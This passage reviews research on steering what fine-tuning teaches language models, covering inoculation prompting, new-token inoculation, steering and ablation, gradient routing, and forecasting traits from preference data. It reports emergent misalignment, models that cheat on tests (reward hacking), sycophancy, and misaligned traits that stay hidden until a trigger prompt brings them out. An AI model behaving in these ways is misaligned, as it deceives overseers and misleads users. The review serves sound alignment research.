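Two groups tested this idea at the same time and gave it the same name. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. The instruction somewhat reduced the use of capitals in GPT-4.1, but not in a smaller Qwen model.

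They then trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow task. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors did not have this effect. This may also explain why insecure code did less harm when Betley and colleagues presented it as material for a security course, since the course gave a reason for the bad code, much as the inoculation prompt does.

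Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the technique to teach a model a skill from flawed examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programs that passed the one test shown and failed on other inputs. When the training included an instruction to write that kind of program, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model also wrote better programs than the original model, probably because the examples still taught it correct syntax and how to follow a request.

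If the prompt works by making the trait likely in advance, prompts that bring out the trait strongly should protect best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt brought out the trait and how well it protected, in four comparisons. In the programming experiment, however, the prompts worked as inoculations even though none of them made the original model cheat, so part of the effect must come from something else. The model may learn to cheat only when it sees that particular prompt. Unrelated prompts such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much less well, so the meaning of the prompt matters too.

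The wording of an inoculation instruction can determine how well it works. Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the assistant praised the user and confirmed a correct answer, which taught it to confirm wrong answers too. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly did not reduce agreement with wrong answers. Similarly, inoculating against "being supportive" could make a model less warm without making it less likely to validate users.

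Some models will not follow the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts for bad medical advice or general malice often failed to produce either, perhaps because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings was an instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

### When users type the prompt back in

An inoculated model may still have the trait and show it when given a prompt like the one used in training. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measured this with reckless advice about sports, finance and medicine, and with odd tastes in art. They used models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and mixed clean examples into the training data. Where the test could show an effect, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed the inoculation prompt.

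To fix this, they inoculate the model with a new token that nobody can type. They add the token to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, until the model associates it with the trait. This takes about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. The token then serves as the whole inoculation prompt, and they delete it before releasing the model. With this method, the original English prompt produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. For sports advice on the Qwen model, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

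The trait remains in the model but is hidden. When Africa and Holmes used the model's weights to search for prompts that bring it out, they recovered much of it in Gemma and some in OLMo, but none in Qwen. The new token also did little to reduce sycophancy, the test closest to validating feelings. After ordinary training, the Qwen model agreed with 29.8% of users' wrong answers. An English inoculation prompt with clean examples lowered this to 17.7%, compared with 27.4% for the new token.

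### Steering and ablation during training

A steering vector can take the place of the prompt. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this method, called preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, and software can extract it from a plain description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). To prevent a trait, the developer steers the model towards it during fine-tuning and stops afterwards.

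Suppose fitting the training answers requires a validation tendency of 5, and the model's tendency is 3. Adding a vector that supplies the other 2 during training means the weights don't need to change, so the tendency is still 3 when the vector is removed. Steering against validation during training would instead increase the model's tendency to validate, because the weights would have to make up for the vector.

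Casademunt and colleagues proposed removing the concept instead, in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning (2025). If v is the concept's direction, with length 1, the activation during training becomes

h → h − (h · v)v

Changes to the weights in earlier layers can then no longer affect the answer through v, so this works only if training can fit the data some other way. In Nadaf's experiment, removing persona directions prevented emergent misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which would be a problem for a developer who needed the narrow skill.

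### Giving a trait its own part of the network

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted material, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking some of the updates that each example would normally cause. In the simplest version, the weights have two parts, A for general use and B for the unwanted material. Ordinary examples can update A, but when an example is flagged as unwanted, the software sets its gradient for A to zero, so it updates only B. After training, the developer deletes B.

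Cloud and colleagues found that B also learns related material that nobody flagged, an effect they call absorption. They trained one model so that it could learn to predict the word "California" only through a single number in its activations. The same number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Once B predicts flagged text well, it also helps predict similar text, which leaves smaller errors for A to learn from. If B raises the probability p of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor 1 − p in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes A's gradient a fifth as large.

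Absorption makes gradient routing useful when labels are incomplete. In a test with children's stories, gradient routing removed a subject more thoroughly than data filtering did whenever some of the relevant stories lacked labels, but the model became worse at the other stories. In a larger model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words related to virology. After they deleted the part of the model those words were routed to and briefly retrained the rest, loss was 0.18 higher on text about dangerous biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary web text.

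In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage by switching B off during training on text that is certainly harmless, so that A learns to work alone. Text that may or may not be harmless updates both parts. They used this method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, but reaching that level took 6% more computation. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, as many as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after an unlearning method.

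A developer can also keep the part and switch it on only for trusted users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a separate removable module for each of four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the method took one training run instead of five. They tested whether the models could relearn a removed subject using only about half a million tokens, so the test represents an attacker with few resources.

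Most of this evidence concerns knowledge. Africa and Holmes compared their new token with a 2026 method by Ward and colleagues that routes unwanted habits into weights developers later delete. It left less of the bad advice behind, but two of the three models also lost more of the good habit in the same examples. All these experiments start from a trait or subject the developer can name and at least partly label.

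### Finding out what preference data will teach

Bhalla and colleagues looked for the trait before training began. They ran the Dolci preference pairs through a model that had finished SFT and used an SAE to list the features active in each answer. A single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score u is the average over its features. If four of a cluster's ten features count as +1, one as −1, and the rest as 0, u is (4 − 1)/10, or 0.3.

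Next, they sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the subjects of both answers, ignoring which answer was preferred. For each group and cluster, they calculated

difference = average u inside the group − average u in all other groups

Subtracting the other groups matters because preferred answers may be longer, which makes many features more likely to appear in them. Ignoring the preference when forming the groups also matters, because otherwise the sorting itself would make the groups differ in their preferences. As a further check, the researchers kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

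They then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The earlier 90% figure comes from this overall view, which starts from features of the answers. A second view, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, explained only 58% of the variation (R² = 0.58). Many of its prompt clusters each made up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they do not measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

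### Trying to block what the data teaches

Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways of blocking traits that they had planted in the training data for Llama 3.1 8B. They used five traits: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts to show it and added preference pairs that rewarded it for 5% of the DPO prompts. This was enough to teach the model every trait. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced the traits substantially. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which are not tied to particular words.

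In DPO, reward shaping adds the trait's score inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(βΔ + λΔs)

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), Δ is how much training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and Δs is how much more of the trait the preferred answer shows. At the start of training Δ is zero, and without shaping the pair updates the model with a strength proportional to 0.5. With shaping, this factor falls to 0.12 if λΔs is 2, because the trait already accounts for most of the preference. If the preferred answer shows less of the trait and λΔs is −2, the factor rises to 0.88. Shaping therefore gives the most weight to pairs in which people preferred an answer even though it showed less of the trait.

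Formatting gave them a harder test with traits that nobody had planted. DPO on Dolci makes the model use more bold type, tables, emoji, dashes and horizontal lines. Bhalla and colleagues tried to block one of these at a time, and a program counted all five in the answers. They reported

recovery = (rate after DPO − rate with the intervention) / (rate after DPO − rate before DPO)

so 100% means that the format is back to its rate before DPO. Token filtering and reward shaping generally did best, with little loss of accuracy on standard tests, although results varied a lot with the tool that detected the format.

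Blocking one format usually reduced the others too. A linear probe trained to find bold type seems to have detected formatted text in general. SAE features were more selective but removed less of the targeted format, probably because an SAE may have several features for bold type in different contexts. With validation and sympathy, the developer would face the same choice between a probe that blocks too much and SAE features that block too little.

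### When training works around the intervention

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to restore the refusals that training on Dolci weakens, in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so they left it out of the results.

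Bhalla and colleagues' first attempt at steering failed. They applied the refusal vector while the model processed the preferred answers, many of which complied with harmful requests. After training, the same vector had less effect on refusal than before, and a new vector computed from the trained model was also weaker than normal. The steering pushed the model towards refusal while the data favoured compliance, so training could lower the loss by making the model less sensitive to the vector. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better, because the vector then helped to account for the refusals in the data. Reward shaping avoids this problem by letting training adjust the whole network instead of forcing a change through one layer.

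Behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt were harder to block. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four of them, but only the invented web links fell by a statistically reliable amount. They used a pattern search to remove the strange fan fiction from the preference data, but DPO still made the model more likely to write it. The SFT data contained a larger set of similar stories, so other preference pairs may have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

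General sycophancy barely responded either. It was already high after SFT, and DPO hardly changed it. Increasing λ brought it back roughly to the SFT level, but further increases lowered accuracy without changing sycophancy. By contrast, reward shaping made the model steadily more playful as λ grew, while its ability fell roughly in proportion. If SFT taught the model to validate feelings, as Rosser and Lee's results suggest, preference training may be too late to block the habit.

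### A cheaper forecast

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict the effect of a dataset without an SAE or preference pairs. Their task is called Data2Behavior. They run each training example through the untrained model, average the activations at the last token, and add this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

a → a + α × average activation of the training data

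In effect, they steer the model with its future training data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named a particular favourite. The datasets used were designed to teach that preference without any visible sign of it.

| Planted favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
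| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge detected none of these preferences. The new method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. But it predicted only a seventh of the actual rise for Reagan, and it predicted a rise for New York when the figure fell. Training on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the fall seems to come from fine-tuning itself, which the method does not imitate.

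Wang and colleagues also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer making a real forecast would not know which value to choose. Wang and colleagues' method needs a specific question, such as what the model's favourite animal is, and so far it evaluates only whole datasets. Bhalla and colleagues' method can reveal a behaviour nobody had thought of and identify the pairs behind it, but it needs two answers to compare. Neither method has been shown to predict a habit like validation from ordinary SFT data.

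### Why formatting was easier to remove from preference training

Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold type from SFT data, but this did not reduce the model's use of bold. Bhalla and colleagues could often undo the increase in bold caused by DPO. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments had different targets. Bhalla and colleagues aimed to return bold to its level before DPO, so if a model used it in 40% of its answers after SFT and 70% after DPO, getting back to 40% would count as a full recovery. Rosser and Lee were trying to eliminate bold during SFT, in a model that already used it after mid-training.

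Preference data also isolate formatting better than SFT data do. If the preferred answer in a pair has more bold type than the rejected one, that difference directly affects the loss, and removing the bold markers eliminates it. An SFT example has no second answer for comparison, and even without its asterisks it may read like the work of a tidy, helpful assistant. If the model already associates such an assistant with bold type, training on the example could still encourage it to use bold.

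This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also used different models and different amounts of data. Rosser and Lee trained a small adapter on 1% of the SFT data, while Bhalla and colleagues used the whole preference set. A commenter objected that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding examples, which, if correct, would explain their result without personas. Applying the same token filter to both stages of one model would separate the effect of the training stage from these other differences. To test the persona explanation, researchers could compare deleting the asterisks with rewriting the answers as plain, unstructured prose.

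### Evidence from frontier models

Most of the experiments on shaping what a model learns used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Bhalla and colleagues tested refusal on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their formatting and planted-trait experiments used only the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Goodfire ran the tests itself and is building the methods into its commercial platform, Silico.

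Inoculation prompting has the best evidence of use in frontier training. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic's risk reports describe using it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 reinforcement learning experiment in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, but warns that it can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The paper also notes that preventative steering is not commonly used in commercial training.

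In reinforcement learning, unlike in SFT, a prompt that asks for bad behaviour makes the model produce more of it for the reward to strengthen. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that inoculated models began to explore risky advice earlier in training. Africa and Holmes also cite work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking.
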